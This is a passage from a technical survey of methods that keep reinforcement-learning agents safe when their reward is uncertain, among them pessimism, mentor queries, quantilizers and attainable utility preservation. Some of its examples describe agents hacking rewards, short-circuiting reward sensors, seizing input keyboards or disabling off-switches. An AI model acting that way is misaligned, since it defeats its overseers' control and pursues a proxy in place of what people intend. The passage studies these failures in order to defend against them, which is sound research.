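the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world-model $\mu$, and $c_E$ is the relative weight of another model, $\mu_E$, which agrees with the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

The true model and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$. The true model's weight seldom falls far, by the same inverse-weight argument that supports the credible set, so the weight of $\mu_E$ seldom does either. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays among the models the agent keeps, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers any action with a positive worst-case value, and asks the mentor if there is none.

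The designers don't have to describe $E$ or know that it is bad. The theorem would hold even if the robot's reward signal measured only speed, because $\mu_E$ is in the class whether or not the event does any harm. But the theorem requires the true world-model to be in the class, and it covers only events that a computer can recognise within a stated limit on time and memory. Cohen notes in a forum post that an action that eventually leads to a disaster is itself an event, so the theorem can cover slow disasters too, though recognising such an action may take more computation than recognising the disaster.

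The theorem applies to new events whether or not they are harmful, so the agent also avoids harmless and beneficial ones until the mentor has caused them. The agent loses some protection whenever the mentor does something new. For example, if the mentor once walks through an empty laboratory, the event "enters a laboratory" has a precedent, and the protection has to come from the more specific event "enters a laboratory that holds an experiment". That event takes longer to describe, so its $c_E$ is likely to be smaller and the agent needs a higher $\beta$.

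### What more pessimism costs

Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 1% and $c_E$ is 0.001. Then $\beta$ has to be above 0.9999995 to keep the chance of causing $E$ below 5%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model starts with a large weight. This lowers the required $\beta$, but even if the weight were close to 1, $\beta$ would have to be above 0.99995, because no evidence can raise $c_E$ before $E$ has happened.

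For any $\beta$ below 1, they also prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. These results assume that the mentor's policy is among the agent's models of the mentor, and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. They don't establish how long this takes. Cohen expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it acts on its own, and to be less likely to outperform a human. He isn't sure how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could confidently call safe. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, worried that the agent might always defer. The theorem rules that out only over an infinite lifetime, so a real machine could still defer for as long as it runs.

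The agent is also impossible to compute except with very simple classes of models. Cohen imagines approximating the worst case with an adversary that takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the plan look bad.

He thinks avoiding some catastrophes requires much less pessimism. In his example, an agent has one model in which its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and another in which it depends on which keys are pressed on a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. If the pessimistic agent keeps the satisfaction model, seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case value, because the operators would be unhappy. This argument is informal, but it suggests that $\beta$ need only be high enough to include one plausible model, rather than a contrived one like $\mu_E$.

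### When a confident agent doesn't ask

Asking doesn't make up for too little pessimism. In the delivery example, A and B have a combined weight of 0.95, so a robot with $\beta = 0.9$ leaves C out of the worst case. Its best plan is then the shortcut, whose lower score under A and B is 8. (Rescaling all the scores in the same way to fit between 0 and 1 would not change the comparisons.)

Suppose the robot knows that the mentor would take the detour. The mentor's score is 4 or 3 if the robot draws A or B in the third step, and 3 if it draws C. All of these are below 8, so the robot doesn't ask. The rule compares the mentor's score with what the robot expects under the models it has kept, and neither number includes the loss of 100 that the shortcut would cause under C. With $\beta = 0.96$, the robot also keeps C, $Y$ drops to 3, and the robot takes the detour or occasionally asks.

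If the true model isn't in the class, the theorem doesn't apply for any $\beta$. The agent can then become confident in a wrong reward and stop asking the mentor for help, because it doesn't expect the mentor to do better.

Kosoy's agent uses a rule that depends less on expected gain. Each of its hypotheses describes how the world responds and how an advisor behaves. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. The agent follows the best policy for a randomly drawn hypothesis, but takes an action itself only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. If the delivery robot worked this way, C alone would be enough to make it delegate at the laboratory, because under C the advisor would never take the shortcut.

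The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, so it can discard the true one. If it starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, the chance of this is at most $\eta N$ by the argument about inverse weights, and Kosoy's regret bound includes a term of that size. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows only as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. The proof covers finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and all the hypotheses share one known reward function, so it would need to be extended to apply to candidate rewards.

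### Learning safety from the mentor alone

Plaut and colleagues don't use candidate rewards. In each round of their model, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent maximises the product of the payoffs across rounds. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

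They assume what they call local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe as the right action for a similar input. If $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the payoff for action $y$ on input $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for some constant $L$.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even under this assumption, the worst-case regret of any algorithm approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The agent might then be almost sure to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

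The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe throughout and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. A wrong action has a risk of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. But the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million rounds is at most about one in 77,000.

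The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complicated. Learning theorists measure this with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension or the stricter Littlestone dimension. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also come from distributions that are not too concentrated. The algorithm then combines two kinds of question:

- At random times, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy in the class that would have acted differently. This is a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm.
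- In other rounds, it draws a policy according to these weights and looks at the action that policy recommends. If no sufficiently similar earlier input led the mentor to choose that action, it asks. Otherwise it takes the action.

The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the risk of each mistake. As the number of rounds grows, total regret and the share of rounds with a question both approach zero.

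The algorithm never uses the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The safety requirement has a very similar form. For each candidate reward, a designer can define a payoff equal to the chance of avoiding an action that is catastrophic under that reward. The agent then does nearly as well as the mentor on every one of these payoffs that satisfies local generalization. Because the algorithm doesn't weight the candidates, the others can't outweigh the true reward.

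The difficulty is then choosing a measure of similarity. If the robot's description of a room records whether it holds an experiment, the laboratory can look unlike the rooms where the mentor took a shortcut, and the robot asks for help. If the description covers only the floor plan, the laboratory looks familiar and the robot goes in. Local generalization fails for that description because two inputs that look almost the same carry very different risks. The robot's random questions don't depend on its confidence, but they are too infrequent to guard against one particular mistake.

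### Earning reward when damage is permanent

The model with products measures only safety, so an agent could do well in it without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds reward, permanent effects and an infinite set of states, with no resets. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent enters a trap in the first round that the mentor would have avoided, every round it then spends there counts against it.

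They show that an algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Since the guarantee holds for every admissible payoff function, they can choose one that reflects where each action is likely to lead. The agent must then visit roughly the same states as the mentor would have and take roughly the same actions there.

The resulting shortfall in reward grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. This is more reassuring than the regret bounds that permit a single huge loss, because rewards here lie between 0 and 1. A permanent disaster early on can reduce the total reward by up to about $T$, so its probability must shrink towards zero as $T$ grows if the mentor avoids it. A harm that lowers the reward in only one round reduces the total by at most 1, so the bound does little to limit such harms.

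The algorithm needs to ask a very large number of questions. If $n$ numbers describe each state, the bound on the number of questions over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million rounds is about 32,000 questions when $n$ is 1, 530,000 when $n$ is 10, and 930,000 when $n$ is 100. Plaut and colleagues call this "only barely sublinear" and suggest that starting with a set of existing demonstrations could greatly reduce the number. They also concede that the algorithm needs perfect distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built such a detector.

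### A mentor who is wrong or slow

These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. A mentor who runs even a small risk in every round is likely to cause a catastrophe eventually, and an agent with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues say it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. Their algorithm can also spread a mentor's mistake, since one bad answer makes the same action look familiar for every similar input.

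In all of these models, the agent asks the mentor to choose an action, not to judge one that the agent proposes. This matters because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have carried it out themselves. For example, a courier who always goes round laboratories out of habit is a safe mentor for the delivery robot, but might see nothing wrong with a plan to go through one.

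The mentor in these models also answers within the round, so asking takes no extra time. If the courier takes an hour to reply, the robot has to do something in the meantime, and even waiting is catastrophic if the parcel is urgent medicine. A slow mentor is therefore useful only if the agent already has something safe to do until the answer arrives.

### Abstaining without a mentor

Providing a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical, and help may arrive too late. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, which scores 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing scores at most 1 but can score arbitrarily far below 0. The agent sees a noisy version of the score, and only when it commits.

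They assume that the score for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, so similar inputs have similar scores. They also assume that committing is beneficial at one fully familiar input, the origin. An input's distance from the origin then measures how unfamiliar it is and limits how bad committing can be.

The agent always abstains outside a trusted ball around the origin, which has radius $\ln T$ for a run of $T$ rounds. It divides the ball into small cubes and keeps an average score for each. It commits in a cube until the evidence shows that this is harmful, even after allowing for noise and for variation within the cube, and then abstains there permanently.

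This agent learns by trial and error only where the possible loss from a mistake is limited. With a million rounds and $L = 1$, the radius is about 13.8, so a single mistake loses roughly 14 points at most. When the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the total shortfall from the best choices grows more slowly than $T$, but it can still be nearly proportional to $T$ if the inputs have many dimensions or are often far from the origin.

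Liaw and Plaut show that if the average distance of the inputs is infinite, there is a reward function for which any algorithm that skips this caution and always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Caution can also fail if every input is at distance $T$. Committing might always score 1, or it might score $1 - LT$, and nothing nearby reveals which. One attempt could lose about $LT$, and never trying could lose $T$. This is Kosoy's trap again, except that the mistake is very damaging instead of permanent.

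The result also assumes that abstaining is harmless for every input. If waiting could cause unlimited loss, as it might with urgent medicine, neither action would be safe. The scores the agent sees must also come from the true reward. If customers rate the delivery robot only on speed, its average score in the relevant cube stays positive even as it keeps ruining experiments.

The trusted ball grows with $T$, and so does the largest loss the agent may risk, but the safety requirement sets a fixed limit $c$. A designer could stay within that limit by fixing the radius at $c/L$ and making the agent abstain everywhere else, but the designer must know $L$ for the true reward. Under C, the shortcut scores 8 in an ordinary room and −100 in the laboratory. If the two rooms are one unit apart, $L$ is at least 108. A limit of 50 then gives a radius of less than half a unit, so a robot that treats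 the ordinary room as its origin stays out of the laboratory. A designer who estimated $L$ from ordinary rooms, where scores might vary by only 2 per unit, would set the radius at 25, which would let the robot into the laboratory.

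## Staying close to behaviour known to be safe

Human couriers almost never ruin experiments, although nobody has written down everything they take care to avoid. A delivery robot that seldom departs from what couriers do should share most of that safety record, even if C isn't among its candidate rewards. It has to depart somewhat to be faster than a courier, so its safety depends on how the designers limit those departures.

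### Sampling from the best of what people do

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the best few per cent of the actions that a reference policy, such as human behaviour, might take. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's then employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares it to a compromise between a human and an agent that maximises expected utility.

Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the probability that the reference policy takes action $a$. The agent ranks the actions by the proxy reward and keeps the best ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen fraction $q$. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. Dividing by $q$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1, so for every action

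$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}.$$

Now take any cost function that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over the actions gives

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,\text{cost}(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,\text{cost}(a).$$

To apply this to the safety requirement, let the cost be 1 if an action is catastrophic under reward $R$ and 0 otherwise. The agent's chance of a catastrophe under $R$ is then at most $1/q$ times the reference policy's, for every $R$ at once. The designers don't have to list the candidate rewards, and the bound doesn't depend on posterior weights, so it holds for the true reward even if the posterior gives that reward little weight.

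If couriers cause a catastrophe in one in a million decisions and $q$ is 0.01, the robot does so in at most one in 10,000. Over 1,000 decisions, the risk could reach about 10%, compared with 0.1% for a courier.

Suppose couriers who come to the laboratory take the detour 98% of the time, wait 1.9% of the time and carelessly take the shortcut 0.1% of the time. The proxy ranks the shortcut first. The robot takes the shortcut with probability 1% when $q = 0.1$, 10% when $q = 0.01$ and 100% when $q = 0.001$. The designers need to know roughly how often people do something catastrophic, but not which action is catastrophic.

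Without further information about the costs, no other rule does better than quantilization. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof of this. The worst cost function puts all the cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor relative to the reference policy, so the best defence is to raise the probability of every favoured action by the same factor. The cost of an action that the reference policy never takes has no limit, because the policy's record contains no information about it.

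Drawing 100 actions from the reference policy and choosing the one with the highest proxy reward gives a similar bound, since no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Training a network to act directly as a quantilizer is harder. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called it an open problem.

### Rare steps and hidden benefits

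The 10% figure assumes that the one-in-a-million rate holds in every situation the robot reaches, which can fail when a disaster takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual choices in a row, and couriers make each with probability 1%, so they make all three once in a million attempts. If the proxy ranks each choice first, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ always makes all three. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

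If the robot chooses a complete plan once, instead of choosing each step separately, the bound holds again, and the three-step disaster has a probability of at most one in 10,000. But the robot can then use only plans that couriers might follow from start to finish, and it selects only once, so it will improve on the couriers less.

The bound also assumes that effects the proxy doesn't measure are never beneficial. Suppose half of all couriers do something helpful that adds 10 points of unmeasured value, and the other half cut corners, which loses 10, so the hidden effects average zero. If cutting corners is faster, a robot with $q = 0.5$ always does it and loses 10 points. Carey proves that when hidden benefits are at most $b$, the guarantee on the agent's average reward can fall by $(1-q)b/q$, which is 10 here. If hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden losses are not, the best guarantee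 comes from either imitating people or maximising the proxy, never from anything in between. Counting only catastrophes avoids this problem, because good deeds don't reduce the count.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. Agents that maximised the proxy reward exploited it in all three. In the first task, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a hopping robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a tactic the true reward penalises.

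The quantilizers earned more true reward than those agents every time, but they seldom improved on plain imitation, and did so substantially only in the hopping task with $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theorem applied. Carey points out that the quantilizers learned from a sample of demonstrations, so they could only approximate the intended probabilities. The shortage of data is severe when $q$ is small, since the best 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

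### When the reward signal is corrupt

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study an agent that observes its reward through a faulty channel. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They model this with a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes.

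If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can do well in every possible world. Each world has a mirror image in which every true reward $r$ between 0 and 1 becomes $1-r$, but the corruption also changes, so the agent observes the same rewards. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so it must do badly in at least one. Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent's largest regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. In the shower example, the robot can't rule out that the shower's reward is correct and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

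They then assume that only a limited number of states are corrupt and that high rewards are common, meaning that for any $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward below $\delta$. They show that even under these assumptions, a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for the corruption can have almost the largest possible regret. They argue that quantilization works better when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

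For example, suppose at most 10 of 10,000 states are corrupt and at least 300 have a true reward of 0.97 or more. If an agent picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least 0.97, goes there and stays, it has at most a one-in-30 chance of picking a corrupt one. Its expected true reward is therefore at least 0.97 × 29/30, or about 0.94 per step. An agent that maximises observed reward could instead go to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

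A one-in-30 chance is too high for a catastrophe, though acceptable for a lost reward. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces the chance to one in 500, but also lowers the guaranteed reward to about 0.5. The assumptions also exclude the worst cases by ruling out traps and letting the agent stay in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues say an agent rarely has that much control outside toy problems.

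Another proposal is to give the agent evidence about a state from outside that state. Suppose a robot's reward sensor short-circuits when it stands in the shower. A supervisor in the laboratory can still tell the robot what standing in the shower is worth, because the short circuit can't affect the supervisor's answer.

### Why a limit on average divergence is weaker

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce text that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is itself a network trained on people's judgements. To keep the language model from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which serves as the reference policy:

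$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which the new policy has changed each action's probability. A quantilizer instead limits the largest such factor, and the difference matters a great deal for rare events. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, but can't raise a one-in-a-million risk above 0.01%. A policy with a divergence of only 0.1 is almost identical to the reference policy on average, but it can raise the same risk to about 1.2%, which is 120 times the quantilizer's limit.

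Whether training leads to such a policy depends on how highly the proxy scores the rare event. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and considers how the error is distributed over the reference policy's outputs. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$. Financial returns are a familiar example, in which one extreme day can outweigh years of ordinary ones.

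They prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policy has as high an average proxy reward as anyone likes and a divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. Its outputs score above $t$ with probability $g/t$, and otherwise it behaves like the reference policy. This raises the average by at least roughly $g$ when $t$ is large. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{g}{t}\,\ln\frac{g/t}{P_0(t)},$$

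where $P_0(t)$ is the probability of a score above $t$ under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero.

Suppose $P_0(t) = 1/t^3$ and $g = 10$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the policy produces the extreme outputs 1% of the time and the divergence is about 0.15. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it produces them once in 100,000 outputs and the divergence is about 0.0003, but the average proxy reward still rises by at least about 10. If the tail were exponential, with $P_0(t) = e^{-t}$, the divergence would stay close to 10 however large $t$ became.

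If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true reward has a light tail, the average true reward of these policies is no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that optimisation achieves nothing, which is milder than a catastrophic action. But these policies could still violate the safety requirement, because their rare high-scoring outputs could include catastrophic ones, which would barely increase the penalty.

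Quantilizers have a related weakness. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises, because the agent selects almost entirely for error. The $1/q$ bound still limits harm, but a very small $q$ may increase the risk without any benefit.

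The results are much better with light tails. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice using two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat with Starling. Most of the results looked like a normal distribution, which has light tails, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for inputs that Starling scored unusually highly. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise the average reward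 by only about 0.02.

This is decent evidence that those two models don't have the problem, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. A light-tailed proxy reward also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of the true reward. Other researchers have found that optimising hard against a reward model eventually makes the outputs worse, which shouldn't happen if its errors are both light-tailed and independent.

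Limiting the proxy reward would rule out heavy tails but can introduce another error. If the designers of a stock-trading agent limit how low its reward can go, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Guarding against every reward that correlates with the proxy

A newer method penalises rare extreme departures much more heavily, and derives the penalty from a set of possible true rewards. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation $\rho$ under the reference policy. They apply the worst-case rule to every reward with that correlation.

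To state the result, rescale the proxy $\hat r$ so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The set contains every reward with the same average and standard deviation whose correlation with $\hat r$ is $\rho$. Let $L(s,a)$ be the number of times more often the new policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ than the reference policy does, and let $m$ be the new policy's average proxy reward. The worst reward in the set is

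$$R^* = \rho\,\hat r - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\frac{L - 1 - m\hat r}{\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the average of $(L-1)^2$ under the reference policy. This reward penalises whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy, except where a higher proxy reward accounts for the increase. The new policy's average under it is

$$\rho m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2},$$

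and the agent looks for the policy that makes this as large as possible.

The reference policy scores 0 on this measure, so a policy with a positive value must be better than the reference if the true reward is in the set. For a policy with $m = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, the value is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 when the correlation is 0.8. When the correlation is 0.4, the value is about −0.52, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

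A policy can make a rare action much more likely with only a small KL penalty. A $\chi^2$ penalty prevents much of this because it squares the factor by which each action's probability changes. Raising the probability of an action from one in a million to 1.2% adds only 0.1 to the KL divergence but about 144 to $\chi^2$.

Occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues, also uses $\chi^2$. When the proxy is on the same scale, ORPO maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. It therefore gives the proxy full weight even when the correlation is low. At a correlation of 0.4, ORPO's penalty for each unit of proxy reward is 0.92 times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, while the new method's is 2.3 times $\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$.

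Liu and colleagues compared the methods on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a tomato-watering gridworld, and RLHF. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded vehicle speed, but the true reward depended on commuting time. The pandemic proxy left out political costs. In the RLHF task, a model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward and one with 8 billion supplied the true reward.

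The new method had higher worst-case scores than ORPO, as expected given that it directly maximises that score, and was competitive with ORPO on the true reward. A better test used 1,000 sampled rewards at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Over a wide range of levels, policies from the new method had the highest average and the lowest variance.

A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best at some correlation levels, but its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

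The guarantee doesn't cover anything the reference policy never does, because the correlation gives no information about the rewards for it. Some trained policies still did such things. Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the worst-case scores, although those runs matter most for safety, and reported separately how often the policies went beyond the reference. More thorough training of the network that estimates $L$ reduced the problem. The network detected no such behaviour in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare events.

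Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $\rho$, and their best settings ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Even a very high correlation does not rule out a catastrophe. Suppose the delivery robot's proxy matches C except when a courier ruins an experiment, which happens once in a million deliveries and loses 100 points. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 5, the correlation is about 0.9998. Raising the chance of ruin to 1% then lowers the worst-case score by 0.2 standard deviations, or 1 point. The robot would accept that risk for a gain in speed worth slightly more than 1 point, because the method limits the average loss, not the probability of a catastrophe.

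### Preserving the ability to do other things

Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing, instead of comparing the agent with people. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* develops the method. The designers choose $n$ auxiliary rewards, which the agent doesn't try to maximise, and the agent keeps track of how well it could do on each one if it tried. Apart from a scaling factor, its reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

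$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{wait})\,\big|,$$

where $R$ is the proxy, $Q_i$ is the best long-run total still available under auxiliary reward $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the absolute value, the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Disabling its own off-switch would let it do better under many rewards, so the penalty discourages that too.

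The auxiliary rewards can be random and unrelated to what people want, because very different goals depend on the same options. If an action permanently cuts the agent off from a tenth of the states it could reach, there is about a 10% chance that a random reward's best state is among them. With 30 random rewards, the chance that at least one has its best state cut off is about 96%.

In one of the gridworlds, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can never retrieve it. An agent with the penalty takes a longer route that leaves the box movable. In another gridworld, the penalised agent does not disable its off-switch. Using a single random auxiliary reward, the method also reduced side effects in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by simple rules.

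The penalty measures changes in what the agent can do, so it misses harm that leaves the agent's abilities unchanged. The delivery robot can still go everywhere it could before it ruined the experiment. If its description of the world includes only its own location and the floor plan, no auxiliary reward can depend on the experiment, so the shortcut has no extra penalty. If the description also includes the experiment, random auxiliary rewards may capture the loss, but the penalty is no larger than for any other permanent change of similar extent.

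### How safe the comparison is

Each of these methods limits harm relative to a reference policy or default, so the limit is worthless if that policy or default is unsafe. MIRI notes that a quantilizer depends strongly on its reference policy. To be 95% confident that couriers cause a catastrophe in no more than one decision in a million, the designers would need about three million independent decisions without a catastrophe. Those decisions would also have to resemble the ones the robot faces, because a perfect record in ordinary buildings is weak evidence of what couriers would do in their first laboratory.

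Designers usually have to learn the reference policy from examples, and the learned version can be much less safe than the people it imitates. If couriers take the shortcut once in a million visits but the learned model gives it a probability of 0.1%, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may take it 10% of the time. Even an accurate model can be too restrictive when people are predictable. If couriers always take the detour, so does the quantilizer, even if a faster safe route exists. Asking a mentor avoids the errors of a learned model, but requires a mentor to be available.

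Attainable utility preservation uses waiting as the default action. Waiting always has a penalty of zero, so the penalty does not discourage the robot from waiting outside with urgent medicine.

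## Testing the requirement in small worlds and on language models

A designer who has picked one of these methods for the delivery robot still has to test whether it keeps the robot out of the laboratory. A failed test during real deliveries would ruin an experiment, so it is better to test in a simulation. There, the designer can write the true reward, hide it from the robot and count how often the robot does something catastrophic.

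### A reward the agent never sees

This kind of test goes back to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a set of small worlds, none larger than 10 by 10 squares, each with two scoring functions. The agent observes the reward function and trains on it. The performance function, which the agent never sees, scores what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a world a robustness problem if the two functions are the same and a specification problem if they differ.

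In one specification problem, the agent has to pass through a square that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode, which represents people switching it off. A longer route crosses a button that disables the switch, and pressing the button earns more visible reward on average. The performance function ignores episodes in which the switch stopped the agent, so by that measure the longer route only wastes steps.

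Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden function. Leike and colleagues expected this, because neither algorithm can account for what the visible reward leaves out. They accept that the test can seem unfair to the agent, but argue that similar situations are likely in real applications.

The safety requirement needs a slightly different test, in which the agent's evidence leaves several candidate reward functions open and, in most runs, the hidden true reward function is one of them. An agent with only one reward function has no disagreement to respond to, so its failure doesn't show how well it would handle disagreement.

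A performance function also mixes safety with success. In another of the gridworlds, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, with a hidden penalty of 10 points if it pushes a box into a corner. An agent that reaches the goal in 10 steps and leaves the box in a corner scores 50 − 10 − 10 = 30. An agent that does nothing for the full 100 steps never moves the box, but it scores −100. Leike and colleagues combined safety and success deliberately so that the performance function could serve as the true reward, but a test of the safety requirement has to count catastrophes separately.

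### Outvoting the true reward on purpose

To test the delivery robot, the designer makes C the true reward and gives the robot evidence only from buildings without experiments. A robot that maximizes the average of the candidate rewards should then ruin the experiment. If it takes the detour instead, the other candidates haven't outweighed C, and the test can't show that a more cautious robot is any safer. The world must also contain a safe action that is worth taking, so that the robot can succeed by doing something other than waiting.

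The designer should then lower C's weight step by step, because rules that look equally safe at one weight can behave differently at another. In the table below, A and B share the remaining weight in the same proportion as before. The credible-set guardrail comes from Bengio and colleagues, with an $\alpha$ of 0.005, and the robot takes the action with the best average among those the guardrail allows.

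| Rule | C at 5% | C at 1% | C at 0.1% | C at 0.01% | C missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | shortcut | shortcut | shortcut | shortcut | shortcut |
| CVaR at 10% | detour | detour | shortcut | shortcut | shortcut |
| Credible set | detour | detour | shortcut | shortcut | shortcut |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | detour | detour | detour | shortcut | shortcut |
| Worst-case rule | detour | detour | detour | detour | shortcut |

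A test that gives C a weight of 5% would show that averaging is dangerous but would not distinguish between the other four rules. Subtracting two standard deviations keeps the robot out of the laboratory until C's weight falls below about 0.08%.

The designer can lower C's weight by giving it a smaller prior or by showing the robot misleading evidence. Both are worth trying, because the credible-set guarantee covers evidence that misleads by chance but not a prior for C that was too low from the start.

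When C is missing, every rule in the table fails because A and B both favour the shortcut. This tests whether a method depends on somebody having thought of the right reward. A quantilizer or a robot that asks a mentor could still do well, since neither needs C on its list.

C should stay the true reward in every run. Drawing a new true reward from the robot's prior for each run, as in the exploding bandit, would hide most failures under C.

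### Counting refusals as well as catastrophes

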